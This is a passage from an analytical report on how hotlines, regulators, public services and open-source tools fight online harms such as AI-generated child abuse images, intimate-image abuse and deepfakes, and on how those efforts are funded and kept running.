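The IWF identified 8,029 realistic AI-generated images and videos of child sexual abuse in 2025, according to Henrys's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high*. These are still a small part of its work, but the number of AI-generated videos had grown more than 260-fold, according to Police Professional's *IWF reports sharp rise in AI‑generated child sexual abuse material online*, and videos generally take longer to assess than pictures.

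NCMEC's AI figures look far more alarming. It received 4,700 AI-related reports in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025, about 7% of that year's total. NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* breaks down the 2025 reports:

| What the report concerned | Approximate number |
|---|---|
| Amazon's AI division, with no information police could act on | 1,100,000 |
| Users who used AI on an abuse file, with no text prompt included | 145,000 |
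| A link to AI, but too little information to tell what it was | 133,000 |
| Users who uploaded a file and typed prompts to try to generate CSAM | 30,000 |
| CSAM that other companies found in training data | 12,000 |
| Users who generated or possessed AI-made CSAM | 7,000 |
| Other uses, such as chatbot conversations about abuse | 3,000 |

Amazon's reports concerned possible CSAM in AI training data, so they reveal little about how much abuse material people make with AI. The Star's *Websites selling child sex abuse doubled in 2025, watchdog says* (2026) nevertheless describes well over a million reports as involving images created with AI tools. Another version of NCMEC's page, *Generative AI*, gives the 2025 total as "more than 400,000", apparently because it leaves Amazon out.

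At least 73% of the AI-related reports therefore gave the police nothing to act on. About 182,000, or 12%, concerned people who possessed, made or tried to make AI-generated CSAM. Some of these reports may also have lacked a name or a location, so the number of useful reports about such people may be lower than 182,000.

Amazon's searches still had a purpose, since a company can remove abuse images from a collection before training a model on it. But a report that omits where an image came from can't help anyone find the child in it. NCMEC says that Amazon's reports improved in early 2026.

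Companies also leave much of the labelling to NCMEC. Since October 2023 they have been able to mark a file as AI-generated on the reporting form. Between 2023 and 2025 they marked just over 11,000 files, while NCMEC staff identified more than 158,000. Without a label, an investigator can waste time searching for a child who doesn't exist. Labelling a photograph of a real child as AI-generated is worse, because police might dismiss it as a fake. NCMEC knows of more than 275 real victims of AI-made material.

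### Can they criticise the companies they rely on?

The IWF depends on companies' fees but is willing to offend the industry. Its members elect three of its 11 trustees, so the industry's representatives can't outvote the independent chair and six other independent trustees. The IWF has publicly complained that end-to-end encryption prevents platforms from finding abuse, and has urged Ofcom, which regulates many of the companies, to be more ambitious.

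NCMEC takes no subscriptions, but it has close ties to the tech industry. Meta supported Take It Down and the software NCMEC uses to share reports with police. ProPublica's *National Center For Missing And Exploited Children* lists Antigone Davis, Meta's head of safety, as a director until December 2022, and Courtney Gregoire, who led digital safety at Microsoft, as a director in 2024.

Even so, NCMEC names companies that submit poor reports. It listed 12 for 2025, including Amazon's AI division, Zoom and Elon Musk's xAI, because more than half of each company's reports lacked enough information to show where the offence happened. It has since reported big improvements at Amazon, xAI and the dating app Grindr.

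This kind of criticism applies only to companies that send reports. More than 2,000 companies have registered with the CyberTipline, but just over 300 reported anything in 2025. The others may have had nothing to report, or may not have looked. US law doesn't require them to look, so NCMEC has little basis for criticizing a company that chooses not to.

### Who checks a secret list?

Neither organisation can publish the images behind its list, and an offender with the hashes could test which files platforms would catch. Outsiders therefore can't easily find mistakes. A single wrong entry could block a lawful picture on dozens of platforms and lead companies to report innocent people to the police.

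NCMEC's analysts review a file at least three times before they add its hash to the list of confirmed CSAM. At the end of 2025, the list held more than 12.1 million hashes, and NCMEC shared it with 78 companies. The companies' own reviewers are an outside check. Google's reviewers rejected very few of its hash matches in the EU in 2024, which suggests that errors are rare.

But that covers only one company in one year, and its reviewers could judge only files that somebody had uploaded. A wrong entry could go unnoticed until an innocent person shared the matching picture. Independent auditors could examine a random sample of the list on secure premises without making it public. If they checked 3,000 entries and found no mistakes, they could be about 95% confident that the error rate was below one in 1,000. That would still allow up to about 12,000 errors on a list of 12.1 million hashes.

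### More reports than the police can use

In 2025 NCMEC traced 1.9 million reports to a particular US state or territory, an average of about 100 a day for each one. Many reports contain several files, and no police force could investigate every report thoroughly.

NCMEC tries to put the most serious cases first. It marked more than 53,000 reports as urgent in 2025, about one in every 400. Its software recognises files that analysts have already labelled, which leaves the staff more time for new images. It also sorts reports by whether they are useful for an investigation. It classed more than 18.8 million as containing enough detail, and 4.5 million as either lacking detail or concerning an image many people had already reported. Those figures add up to more than the year's 21.3 million reports, so they may count some reports twice.

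Companies can now also combine incidents into far fewer reports when thousands of people share the same shocking video, often in outrage. Meta started doing this in March 2024. Souras, NCMEC's chief legal officer, told Congress that the CyberTipline's total fell from 36.2 million reports in 2023 to 20.5 million in 2024, a drop NCMEC had expected.

Other changes have pushed the total back up. The REPORT Act of 2024 required companies to report child sex trafficking and online attempts to lure children, in addition to CSAM. Reports of luring rose from 546,333 in 2024 to more than 1.4 million in 2025, according to NCMEC's *2025 Impact Report*. A lower total isn't always better, because some of these reports may lead police to a child in immediate danger.

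The quality of each report matters more than the number of reports. More than 10% of the industry's reports in 2025, or at least two million, had too little information to show where the offence took place. NCMEC spent $21.7 million on its exploited-children casework in 2023, or about 60 cents for each report that year, so it can't make up for what companies leave out.

### What if the government money stopped?

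NCMEC's government income rose from $50.3 million to $51.7 million in 2025, according to ProcurementExpress' *Audit 358767* and *Audit 407397* (2026). The cancellation of so many research grants that year makes NCMEC's reliance on the government look risky, but politicians who called misinformation research censorship did not object to the search for abused children. However, this income has barely grown since 2023, and NCMEC's wages and other costs have probably risen faster.

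Savings give both organisations time to react to a cut. If a service loses an amount L from its yearly income and doesn't reduce its spending, its reserves R will last for:

T = R / L years

At the end of 2024, NCMEC had about $61 million in investments. If it lost its $43 million federal grant and could spend all of those investments, they would cover the loss for about 17 months. The IWF had £4.86 million in free reserves in March 2025. If it lost a quarter of its subscriptions, or £1.2 million a year, its reserves would cover the loss for about four years. TrueMedia had two months' costs in the bank when its donor's first year of funding ended.

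The IWF has a different problem. Between the years ending in March 2021 and March 2025, its income rose by 56% but its spending rose by 94%, according to the Charity Commission's *Financial history*. After years of surpluses, it spent slightly more than it received in 2024–25. Some of that spending was a planned investment in new services and a larger office, but the IWF can't let spending outgrow income for long.

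NCMEC's exclusive position protects it from competitors, but it also means that no other organisation has the staff, software and police contacts to take over quickly. A delay in one federal grant could therefore affect investigations in 170 countries and territories.

### Could other harms have a list like this?

Hotlines have spread widely because most countries agree that child sexual abuse images are illegal. INHOPE's *Annual Report 2025* lists 57 hotlines in 52 countries in its network, which exchanged more than 4.7 million records of suspected child sexual abuse material that year. But the agreement has limits. The IWF works against photographs and videos of abuse anywhere in the world, but removes drawings and other non-photographic images only if they are on British servers.

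NCMEC already notifies companies about some material beyond illegal images. This includes lawful pictures of identified victims, such as ordinary photographs that offenders share alongside the abuse images, and posts that reveal a victim's personal details. Each company decides under its own rules whether to remove the material, so the notices work only when companies choose to act on them. NCMEC publishes lists of the notices that led to removal and those that didn't.

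Intimate images of adults are harder to list than CSAM because the same picture may be lawful or abusive depending on whether the person in it agreed to its publication, and an analyst can't tell that from the picture. StopNCII therefore lets the person in the picture decide whether to list it, which also avoids the need for a large staff of reviewers. But a dishonest user could submit somebody else's lawful picture, so platforms have to check matches themselves.

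Hotlines and hash lists are poorly suited to political deepfakes. The same clip can be a lie in one post, a joke in another and evidence in a journalist's article, and all three copies have the same hash. Nobody in the clip has an undisputed right to have it removed, since a politician could use such a right to suppress a real recording. A list of disputed political videos would also lack the IWF's steady income, because platforms have no legal need for one. They had no legal need for fact-checkers either, and Meta and TikTok cut what they paid them. If a government gave one group an official role in choosing the videos, it would invite the accusation of censorship that the Stanford researchers faced.

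Scam adverts are a better candidate for a shared list. Fraud is illegal almost everywhere, scammers can show the same fake endorsement to millions of people, and the celebrity in it can confirm that it is false. Banks that have to refund victims would have a reason to help pay for the list. But they would need the platforms to use it, and the platforms earn money from the adverts it would block.

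## Can governments run these defences as a public service?

Australia and South Korea run free services that get abusive images removed from the internet. Taxpayers fund them, so they don't need donors or paying customers, and the Australian one can order a website to take an image down. But public money depends on politics. In December 2024 the US Congress let an office that countered foreign propaganda expire, and the following April a globally used list of software flaws came within hours of losing its funding. A government can also order companies to do the work, as the United States has done with intimate images since May 2026.

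### Australia's eSafety Commissioner

Australia created the office now called the eSafety Commissioner in 2015 to protect children online, and later extended its work to adults. Under the Online Safety Act 2021, Australians can complain to it about intimate images shared without consent, bullying of a child, serious abuse of an adult, and illegal content such as child sexual abuse material.

Suppose a man finds that a former partner has posted an intimate picture of him. An eSafety investigator first reports the picture to the platform. This report has no legal force, but platforms usually act on it. If the platform does nothing, the Commissioner can send the platform, its hosting company or the person who posted the picture a notice to remove it within 24 hours. Anyone who ignores the notice risks a fine.

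The image team didn't have to send any such notices in the year to June 2025, according to ACMA's *Australian Communications and Media Authority annual report 2024–25* (2025). ACMA is the communications regulator that employs eSafety's staff, and its report gives these results for the year:

| Type of complaint | Complaints | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Intimate images | 6,596 | Success in 96.2% of cases where eSafety finished taking action |
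| Bullying of children | 3,406 | Success in 766 of the 848 cases it raised with platforms |
| Abuse of adults | More than 3,600 | Platforms removed content after nearly 79% of 218 informal messages |
| Illegal content | 19,821 | More than 97.5% of the most serious investigations finished in two working days |

The success rates overstate what a typical complainant gets. The 766 successful bullying cases are about 90% of those eSafety took to a platform, but only 22% of all bullying complaints. Some of the other complaints were about posts that had already disappeared or weren't serious enough for the law to cover. Only about 10% of adults' complaints about abuse met the legal test. "Success" can also mean that eSafety warned the abuser or, in image cases, told the police.

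Most complaints about intimate images don't involve a published picture. Nearly half, 2,852, came from people being blackmailed with the threat of publication, while 472 concerned images posted online. Only 52 were classed as digitally altered, so deepfakes made up less than 1% of complaints. Blackmail remained common afterwards, and eSafety received more than 2,000 complaints about sexual extortion in the second half of 2025.

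eSafety had 222 staff in June 2025 and spent A$57.6 million that year. The government supplied A$49.1 million, and the office ran a deficit of A$7.3 million. The spending works out at about A$1,700 per complaint, but that overstates the cost of handling one, because eSafety also writes rules for the industry and trained more than 47,000 people that year.

Much of eSafety's funding has no end date. In an earlier budget, the government added A$33.7 million a year to a permanent base of A$10.3 million, according to the Australian Government's *Online Safety*. Funding for 2026–27 is A$70 million, according to a press release carried by Medianet (2026). The same budget cut eSafety's funding by A$330,000, or about half of 1%, according to MLex's *Australia's privacy, online safety regulators see cuts in budget* (2026).

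A bigger budget may not pay for more takedowns, because the government keeps giving eSafety new duties. In 2025–26 the agency received A$16.2 million, including money for 40 staff, to enforce Australia's ban on social media accounts for under-16s, according to eSafety (2026). It was also investigating X over child abuse material, and eSafety (2026) said reports of X's chatbot Grok generating such material had increased its concerns.

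eSafety's powers are weakest against foreign pornography and "leak" sites. Many have no contact address, and some hide their location. eSafety also reported growing resistance from some large international platforms, which it linked to political change and cuts to safety teams.

### Australia's new law

On 25 November 2026 the Australian parliament passed a law that requires platforms to find and reduce foreseeable risks before people get hurt. Companies that fail to do so can be fined A$109 million or up to 5% of global revenue, and users will be able to sue them (Stan, 2026, *Australia passes online safety law letting users sue big tech*). A government review had concluded that focusing on removing harmful material was "no longer sufficient" (Office of Impact Analysis, *Digital Duty of Care Model for Online Safety*).

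The law also gives eSafety more power over "nudify" apps. The September draft of the Australian Department of Infrastructure's *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026) would let the Commissioner order an app store or search engine to drop such a tool within 24 hours. She could also order a search engine to stop linking to an intimate image if she had already sent a removal notice. This could help with foreign sites that ignore eSafety, because far fewer people will find a picture that doesn't appear in search results. Parliament amended the bill after this draft, so the final wording may differ.

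The Senate Environment and Communications Legislation Committee's *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026) also lists the bill's research provisions, including schemes for access to data, which monitoring groups have struggled to get from platforms.

The new powers may not last. The opposition leader, Angus Taylor, called the law "authoritarian" and promised to repeal it if he wins the 2028 election, according to ABC News' *Australia passes online safety law* (2026). The US ambassador said that vaguely defined harms and large fines would push platforms to censor lawful speech. These objections mainly concern the broad duty on platforms. Removing a private picture published without its subject's consent is much harder to call censorship, so a future government could drop the duty and keep the takedown service.

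### South Korea's support centre

South Korea's Central Digital Sex Crime Victim Support Center is part of a public institute under the Ministry of Gender Equality and Family (Women's Human Rights Institute of Korea, *Trends in image deletion support in South Korea*). It helps victims rather than regulating websites. It gets images deleted, watches for new copies, offers counselling, and refers people to police, lawyers and doctors.

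In 2025 the centre helped 10,637 people and worked on 318,020 deletions, about 30 per person, according to Asia Business Daily's *Digital Sex Crimes*. Two years earlier it worked on 245,416, Asia Business Daily reported. These figures count the centre's efforts, so they don't show how many copies went offline for good.

Fake images take up much more of the centre's time than they do in Australia. The centre received 423 reports of manipulated images in 2023 and 1,384 in 2024, according to the South China Morning Post (2025). In 2025 it recorded 1,616, and women were the victims in 1,581 of them. More than nine in ten victims of these fakes were in their teens or twenties.

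The centre's workload can grow even when fewer new victims come forward, because people keep reposting the same pictures and the centre can't close a case after the first deletion. In 2025 the number of new victims fell by 10.3%, while the number who needed continuing help rose by 26.3%. If these two groups include everyone the centre helped, about 45% of them needed continuing help in 2025, up from 37% the year before.

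If n new victims arrive each year, and a share s of all the people helped in one year still need help in the next, the number of cases eventually settles at:

caseload = n / (1 − s)

The 2025 figures imply about 5,800 new victims and a share of 47%. Together, these give a caseload of about 10,900, close to the present level. If the share rose to 60%, the caseload would grow to 14,500 without any increase in new victims. A government that budgets only for new cases would therefore leave the service short of staff.

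Most of the images are beyond the reach of Korean law. The centre dealt with 26,658 websites in 2025, and 70.8% of them used servers in the United States. It has connected its deletion system directly to NCMEC's CyberTipline and begun to work with the IWF on servers in countries such as Britain, the Netherlands and Russia. Both partners deal mainly with images of children, so working with them helps adult victims less.

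South Korea's government planned to bring several agencies together in May 2026 to impose stronger penalties on websites that repeatedly refuse to cooperate, and to block the material faster. Blocking stops most people in the country from seeing a page, but the picture stays online for everyone else.

### The CVE list's narrow escape

A public service with worldwide support can still depend on one contract. CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) is a free list that gives each publicly known software flaw a number. For example, a flaw found in 2021 in Log4j, a widely used piece of software, is CVE-2021-44228. Security companies, software makers and government agencies all use that number, so they know they are talking about the same flaw. As with the hash lists, one organisation maintains CVE and thousands of others build it into their own systems, though CVE doesn't deal with AI harms.

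MITRE, an American nonprofit, runs the list, and CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, pays for it. On 15 April 2025, MITRE warned that the funding would end the next day. The website would stay up, but MITRE would stop adding new flaws, according to KrebsOnSecurity's *Funding Expires for Key Cyber Vulnerability Database* (2025). Users could still have looked up old flaws, but attackers tend to exploit new ones quickly.

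CISA extended the contract that night, as Nextgov's *CISA extends MITRE-backed CVE contract hours before its lapse* (2025) reported. It could act quickly because the contract already contained an option to extend. According to CyberInsider, the extension was for 11 months, which moved the deadline to March 2026.

The scare led others to prepare replacements. Members of CVE's board launched a nonprofit, the CVE Foundation, to make the list more independent, according to Tenable's *MITRE CVE Program Funding Extended For One Year* (2025). The EU started its own database, and private companies reserved blocks of CVE numbers to keep labelling new flaws, according to daily.dev's *CVE program funding secured, easing fears of repeat crisis*. Forrester's *MITRE-geddon Averted, But Fragility In CVE Processes Remains* argues that a service this important shouldn't depend on federal funding to one nonprofit.

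Extra lists reduce that risk, but CVE is valuable because everyone uses the same number for the same flaw. If an American list and a European one numbered flaws separately, every security team would have to match them up, and some flaws would be missed. A backup works best if it can take over the existing list and stays on standby until then.

CVE's funding became more secure in 2026. CISA and MITRE renegotiated the contract, and the list apparently moved from optional spending to a protected line in CISA's budget, according to CSO's *CVE program funding secured, easing fears of repeat crisis* (2026). In January, the board heard that there would be "no funding cliff in March", and CISA told CSO the programme was fully funded. But even board members haven't seen the contract, so they can't judge how long the protection will last.

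Few tools against AI harms would be rescued as quickly as CVE was. Large companies and the government would have felt its loss within days, and they complained at once. The users of a victim-support service have much less influence, and many don't want to say publicly why they need it.

### The Global Engagement Center

The State Department's Global Engagement Center had powerful opponents as well as supporters. President Obama set it up in 2016 to counter terrorist propaganda, and Congress soon expanded its job to include propaganda from foreign governments. In November 2023, it exposed a Russian plan to secretly place articles in Latin American news outlets. By 2024 it had about 120 staff and a yearly budget of around $61 million.

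The US State Department's Global Engagement Center closed on 23 December 2024, when its legal authority ran out. Congress had considered an extension but left it out of that month's spending law. The department moved some of the center's work to a smaller office. Secretary of State Marco Rubio closed that office in April 2025, saying that the center had worked to silence Americans.

The critics' best evidence was a $100,000 award to the Global Disinformation Index, a British group that rates news sites so that advertisers can avoid those it considers likely to spread disinformation. In 2022 the group published a list of the ten riskiest American news sites, and conservative or libertarian outlets dominated it. Two conservative publications, the Daily Wire and The Federalist, joined the state of Texas in suing the State Department in 2023. They argued that the government was funding tools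 that drove away their readers and advertisers.

The Center replied that its job was to counter foreign propaganda and that its award supported the group's work abroad. Even if that is right, money for one part of an organisation can help the rest, and a government office has good reason not to fund anyone who ranks its own country's press. But the award was a small part of the Center's spending, and Congress could have banned such grants while keeping the work on Russian and Chinese campaigns.

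The expiry date made the Center easier to close. Its opponents only had to keep an extension out of one spending bill, rather than win a majority to abolish it. The EU's exemption for scanning private messages also lapsed without an extension. Opponents of eSafety, by contrast, would have to win an election and pass a repeal through both houses of parliament.

### Research programmes and public monitors

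Governments can also pay for defences without running a service for the public. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, started its Media Forensics programme in 2016 and followed it with Semantic Forensics in 2020. They produced tools to detect manipulated media, work out where it came from and describe how it was made. Semantic Forensics ended in September 2024.

DARPA then began passing the tools to other government agencies and working with companies to sell them. It put many of the tools in an open-source repository. The Digital Safety Research Institute, a nonprofit, took on the research in 2025. It also runs the programme's public competition for new detection methods and awards research grants.

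A planned ending suits DARPA, which develops technology for others to use. But the agencies that received the tools now have to keep retraining them. A journalist can download what is in the repository, but can't send DARPA a suspicious video and ask whether it is genuine.

Incident tracking is cheaper to maintain, especially if software does most of it. The OECD, an organisation of 38 mostly wealthy countries, runs the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. Its software searches news reports for harms involving AI, groups articles about the same event and sorts the events by type. The AI Incident Database relies on human editors for that work and has struggled to fund them.

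The OECD's members share its costs, so an election in one country can't close its monitor, although a large member could cut its contribution. The monitor's main weakness is that it depends on press coverage. A deepfake of a film star may produce hundreds of articles, while a deepfake of a teenager that classmates pass around may produce none. The monitor's count can therefore rise because there is more harm or just because there is more coverage.

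*UK plans information defence centre as AI deepfake threat grows* (McConvey, 2026) reports that Britain is planning a more active body, the National Centre for Information Defence, to detect and disrupt information attacks by hostile states. The centre could run into the same dispute as the Global Engagement Center, because British people will repeat some foreign stories, and some will believe them. It would be easier to defend if it published its findings and left platforms and courts to decide what to remove.

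### The TAKE IT DOWN Act

A government can spend far less by requiring platforms to remove the material themselves. The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people, including realistic AI fakes, without their consent, and requires platforms to remove them. The law is separate from NCMEC's hash service of the same name, which platforms join voluntarily.

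The duty on platforms took effect on 19 May 2026. It covers websites and apps where users post their own material, such as social media. A victim identifies the image in a signed request to the platform and states that they didn't consent to its publication. The platform then has 48 hours to remove the image and any identical copies it knows of, according to JURIST's *US Federal Trade Commission warns 12 ‘nudify’ websites* (2026).

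The FTC, which also took action against Workado, enforces this part of the law. A platform can face a civil penalty of $53,088 for each violation, according to Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026), so one that ignored 1,000 valid requests could owe about $53 million. The FTC's *Take It Down Act enforcement starts now* (2026) suggests that platforms give each request a number and keep the victim informed.

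Victims can report a platform on a government website if it ignores them or offers no way to request removal, according to the FTC (2026). The agency uses these complaints to investigate companies. Unlike eSafety, it doesn't assign an investigator to get a particular picture removed, so a victim whose request fails may have to wait for a case against the whole platform.

In one of its first steps under the new duty, the FTC sent warning letters to 12 companies that offer nudify tools. It said they appeared to be breaking the law because they gave victims no way to ask for images to be removed. A company could comply by adding a request form and honouring the requests, while continuing to make fake nudes for its customers. The notices in Australia's draft law would target the tools themselves.

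### Will platforms remove too much?

Civil-liberties groups such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation warn that people will use the Act to remove lawful pictures. Someone could report an unflattering news photograph, a political cartoon or legal pornography. Unlike American copyright law, which also relies on removal requests, the Act doesn't require platforms to hear from the person who posted the picture and has no specific penalty for a false request. Trump added to the concern in March 2025 when he told Congress that he planned to use the Act himself, saying nobody was treated worse online than he was.

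The incentives support the critics. Let q be the chance that a request is valid, e the chance that the FTC penalises the platform for ignoring a valid one, L the penalty, and B what a lawful post is worth to the platform. Removing the picture without checking costs the platform less than leaving it up when:

q × e × L > (1 − q) × B

Suppose the FTC penalises one failure in 100 and a typical post is worth $1 to the platform. The platform is then better off removing any picture with more than about a one-in-500 chance of being an abusive image. Paying a reviewer $2 to check it would cost more than the post is worth. The Act also gives platforms immunity for removals in good faith, which makes removing the picture even safer for them.

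Supporters of the law reply that wrongly removing a lawful picture does less harm than leaving an intimate image up, because a platform can restore the picture later, while the image may spread within a week to sites where nobody can get it removed. The Korean centre's growing number of continuing cases shows how hard it is to stop an image once people start to repost it. The law also covers only sexual images, so a platform can dismiss most abusive requests, such as one about a politician's speech, at a glance.

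That reply justifies a short deadline, but it doesn't explain why the person who posted the picture has no right to object. Congress could keep the 48 hours and add an appeal after removal, with a penalty for anyone who knowingly files a false request. The picture would stay down during the appeal, so a genuine victim would lose little.

Australia protects lawful posts differently, by putting an investigator between the complainant and the platform. This check seems useful, at least for some kinds of complaint, because about nine in ten complaints from adults about online abuse failed the legal test. Many of those concerned insults or alleged defamation, which are harder to judge than nudity, so the share of invalid requests under the American law is probably much lower.

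The FTC's complaint site collects reports of images that platforms failed to remove, but not of lawful pictures they removed by mistake, so the FTC can't use it to measure how often those mistakes happen. To do that, it would need platforms to publish how many requests they receive and reject, and to let outside researchers check a sample of what they removed.

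## Does publishing the code keep a tool running?

Publishing the code lets other people run a tool, but somebody still has to repair it, retrain it and pay for the servers. TrueMedia.org released its software in January 2025, and nearly two years later its service is still closed to most of the public. Osprey, a moderation program that Discord gave away, has done better because companies such as Bluesky rely on it every day.

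### Code, model and service

Three parts of a detection tool can survive separately. The code contains the instructions for training the detector and running the website. The trained model consists of weights, the numbers the detector learned from examples. The service is everything that lets a journalist upload a video and get an answer, including servers, staff and contracts with other companies.

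A journalist who can't program can't use a detector's published code or weights. A programmer who has only the code must collect thousands of labelled fakes and train the detector again. With the weights as well, the programmer can check a file the same day, but the detector's training won't cover generators that appeared later.

### What became of TrueMedia's code

TrueMedia published its detectors, its web application and a program that checked posts on X (*Open source release*, 2025). It chose the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change or sell the software. The exception is a video detector that the team adapted from a design by Wodajo, Atnafu and Akhtar in *Deepfake Video Detection Using Generative Convolutional Vision Transformer*. It has a different licence, so a company that wants to sell a product based on it has to check those terms separately.

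Kim, who led the machine-learning work, wrote on Miraflow's website that the team was "open-sourcing all our models". But the release left out the weights. On 3 February 2025 the team wrote in *TrueMedia.org ML Models Collection* (2025), the detectors' page on the code-sharing site GitHub, that it hadn't yet given the weights to anyone because it was still working out how to prevent misuse. Researchers could request them by email if they described their project and agreed to ethical guidelines. The organisation has since closed, so requests may now go unread.

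The web application is also hard to restart. The instructions in *deepfake-app* list what a new operator needs: a hosting account, a database, file storage, an outside log-in service, and a second program to fetch pictures and videos from social media posts. The operator also has to arrange its own detection services. TrueMedia put the whole system's accuracy at over 90% and credited continuous tuning of a mix of its own and other organisations' detectors. The release couldn't include the other organisations' detectors or the people who did the tuning. One of those people, hannahyklee (2025), recalls in *Open sourcing TrueMedia.org's contributions* spending much of 2024 testing new methods and analysing media that was circulating online, work that stopped when the team broke up.

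Hardly anyone seems to have continued the work in public. The note of 3 February 2025 is the latest dated entry on the detectors' page, and the team never published a numbered release. According to the application's page, nobody maintains the code and the project accepts no corrections or questions. Others can still copy and improve the code, but GitHub showed only eight copies of the application and seven of the detectors.

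Georgetown University is the main exception. Its team includes a research engineer, a postdoctoral researcher, students and volunteers who label examples. GeekWire reported that Etzioni, TrueMedia's founder, agreed to advise the team informally. Three of the detectors in the 2025 release were for video, but TrueMedia's *Tools* lists video checks as still "to come". The new team evidently still had to do most of the work of building a service, even with the code.

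### A detector that a university lab hosts

Siwei Lyu's media forensics lab at the University at Buffalo has kept both the code and the service for its DeepFake-o-Meter available. Users open a free account, upload a file and choose among several detectors, each of which gives a percentage chance that the file is AI-generated. The lab doesn't combine these percentages into a verdict. Most results arrive in under a minute, according to the university's *UB's DeepFake-o-Meter democratizes deepfake detection* (2024).

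The site received about 6,300 files in its first ten months, or roughly 20 a day. TrueMedia, with its paid staff, handled about ten times as many. Users can let the lab train detectors on their files, which gives Lyu the examples he needs of what people encounter online. Running the site therefore supports his research as well as the public, whereas TrueMedia's donor got no such benefit.

The lab has kept the site at least partly up to date. The site offered 18 detectors when Tattle's *A Look at Open-Source Deepfake Detection by reviewing the Deepfake-o-Meter paper* (2025) examined it in March 2025, and the lab added several more that November. In January 2026, the lab reported that fact-checkers at the news agency AFP had used the site on a video. However, the three image detectors it added in November 2025 use methods first published in 2022 and 2023. Unless the lab retrained them on recent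 fakes, they probably miss much of what newer generators produce.

The site could also lose its funding. The National Science Foundation and the university paid for it, and the foundation cancelled other grants for deepfake detection in 2025. A small service that a professor needs for research can survive a year with little funding more easily than one that has to pay staff, but it may close when the professor retires or changes research topic.

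### ROOST

Discord and other companies lost Smyte's protection when Twitter bought the firm in 2018, and Discord had to build its own safety systems from scratch. Clint Smith, Discord's chief legal officer, told Platformer (*An overdue idea for making the internet safer*, 2025) that other companies had already built the same things and kept them private. Engineers who moved between companies complained of having to rebuild the same tool at each one.

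In February 2025 Discord, Google, OpenAI and Roblox launched a nonprofit, ROOST (Robust Open Online Safety Tools), to make such tools and give them away. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, was also a founding partner. Platformer put the initial funding at $27 million. ROOST later put it at $28.5 million, including both cash and contributions in kind.

ROOST started with software that already worked. In July 2025, ROOST (2025) announced that it had bought the technology of Cove, a startup with customers such as Notion using its moderation software, and that Discord was donating its Osprey software. Donors funded the purchase, and the law firm Perkins Coie provided its services for free. ROOST rebuilt Cove's product as Coop.

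Coop organises the work of human reviewers. Suppose a user of a small chat app uploads an abuse picture that is already on a hash list:

1. A hash-matching program connected to Coop finds the match, and Coop puts the picture in a queue for the right reviewers.
2. A reviewer sees the picture with the surrounding conversation and the user's history.
3. The reviewer picks an action, such as removing the picture and suspending the account. The app can require a reason for each decision.
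4. Coop passes the decision to the app and records it.
5. Coop sends NCMEC a report, which now automatically includes the user's IP address.

The address can help police work out where an offence happened, which many companies' reports have left unclear.

Osprey checks behaviour as well as content. A platform sends it a stream of events, such as new accounts, log-ins and messages, and Osprey tests each event against rules the platform's analysts have written. A rule might flag any account less than a day old that sends the same link to 50 strangers. If the rule catches a scammer, the analyst can search past events for other accounts that behaved the same way. Coop and Osprey still work separately, but ROOST plans to connect them so that reviewers' decisions help analysts improve the rules.

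### Who uses the tools in 2026

Osprey became public in late 2025. By the release of version 1.1.0 in 2026, it was processing more than 50 million events a day at organisations such as Bluesky, according to ROOST. Coop followed with a first version in February 2026 and version 1.0 later in the year. ROOST's *Coop 1.0* names one user, the messaging app Kyodo, whose chief executive said the software had "totally transformed how we protect people". Another, which ROOST doesn't name, has tens of millions of users and estimates that Coop cut its yearly spending on safety tools by about 95%.

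That estimate is hard to assess without knowing whether it includes the engineers who run Coop. Both accounts also come from ROOST, which has an interest in finding satisfied users.

These tools should last longer without retraining than TrueMedia's detectors. A review queue doesn't become less accurate when a new image generator appears, and an analyst can rewrite an Osprey rule in an afternoon. ROOST has deliberately left building detectors, which go out of date, to others, and helps platforms use models that companies such as OpenAI, Roblox and Mistral have released. If one of those models becomes outdated, a platform can replace it and keep the rest of the system.

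Users can also repair a tool. Bluesky's moderation depends on Osprey, so its engineers have a reason to fix faults in it, and other platforms can then use those fixes. Nobody is known to run TrueMedia's old application in this way.

But volunteers and other companies' employees can stop contributing when their priorities change. In May 2026, ROOST (2026) reported "numerous community contributions" but did not say how many contributors it had. It had not yet hired any full-time engineers for its development team, and it warned that some planned features depended on continued funding and a larger team.

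ROOST's announcements up to November 2026 include new models, new board members and a research project, but no second round of funding. At TrueMedia's rate of spending, ROOST's $27 million would last about ten years. But ROOST has a much broader job and may spend faster, and some of its support came in kind, which can't pay salaries.

### Do free tools help small platforms?

One criticism of ROOST is that large technology companies pay for it, so they can end it. Google helped to fund the nonprofit in 2025 and is closing its own free tool, Perspective, this month. Other large platforms, including Meta, Reddit and Snap, weren't launch partners. If a funder leaves, the open licences let others keep using the code they already have, but ROOST could lose the money for security fixes and support.

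Funders might also steer the nonprofit towards their own needs. ROOST reduces that risk by letting each platform write its own content rules, and its new board members include Maria Ressa, a Nobel Peace Prize winner who runs the news site Rappler. Much of what it has released so far is more useful to companies that can't afford their own systems than to Google or OpenAI.

The more practical objection is that small platforms lack the staff to run free software. Let P be what a commercial supplier charges each year, H the cost of servers, e the share of an engineer's time that a free tool needs, and W the engineer's yearly cost. The free tool saves money when:

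P > H + e × W

Suppose an engineer costs £80,000 a year. A medium-sized platform that pays a supplier £100,000 a year could instead run a free tool for £50,000, with £10,000 going on servers and £40,000 on half an engineer's time. A small forum might pay the supplier only £15,000, but running the free tool would cost it £24,000 if it needed £4,000 of servers and a quarter of an engineer's time. A forum run by volunteers may have no engineer to spare.

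ROOST's roadmap supports this objection. Users told the nonprofit that Coop was too complex to install easily, partly because of design choices left over from when it was a commercial product. Analysts who wanted to change an Osprey rule had to edit files on GitHub, as a programmer would. Many organisations had also struggled to install a free hash-matching system from Meta, so ROOST built it into Coop and holds regular sessions to help people use it.

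Coop 1.0 is simpler to install, and Kyodo's small team manages to run it. But Kyodo's chief executive praised ROOST's support, and a nonprofit can't give thousands of forums that much attention. Having one organisation run Coop for many small platforms would solve more of the staffing problem than improving the code again. That organisation would need a steady income, which free code was supposed to make unnecessary.

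### Dynabench and the requirements for lasting tools

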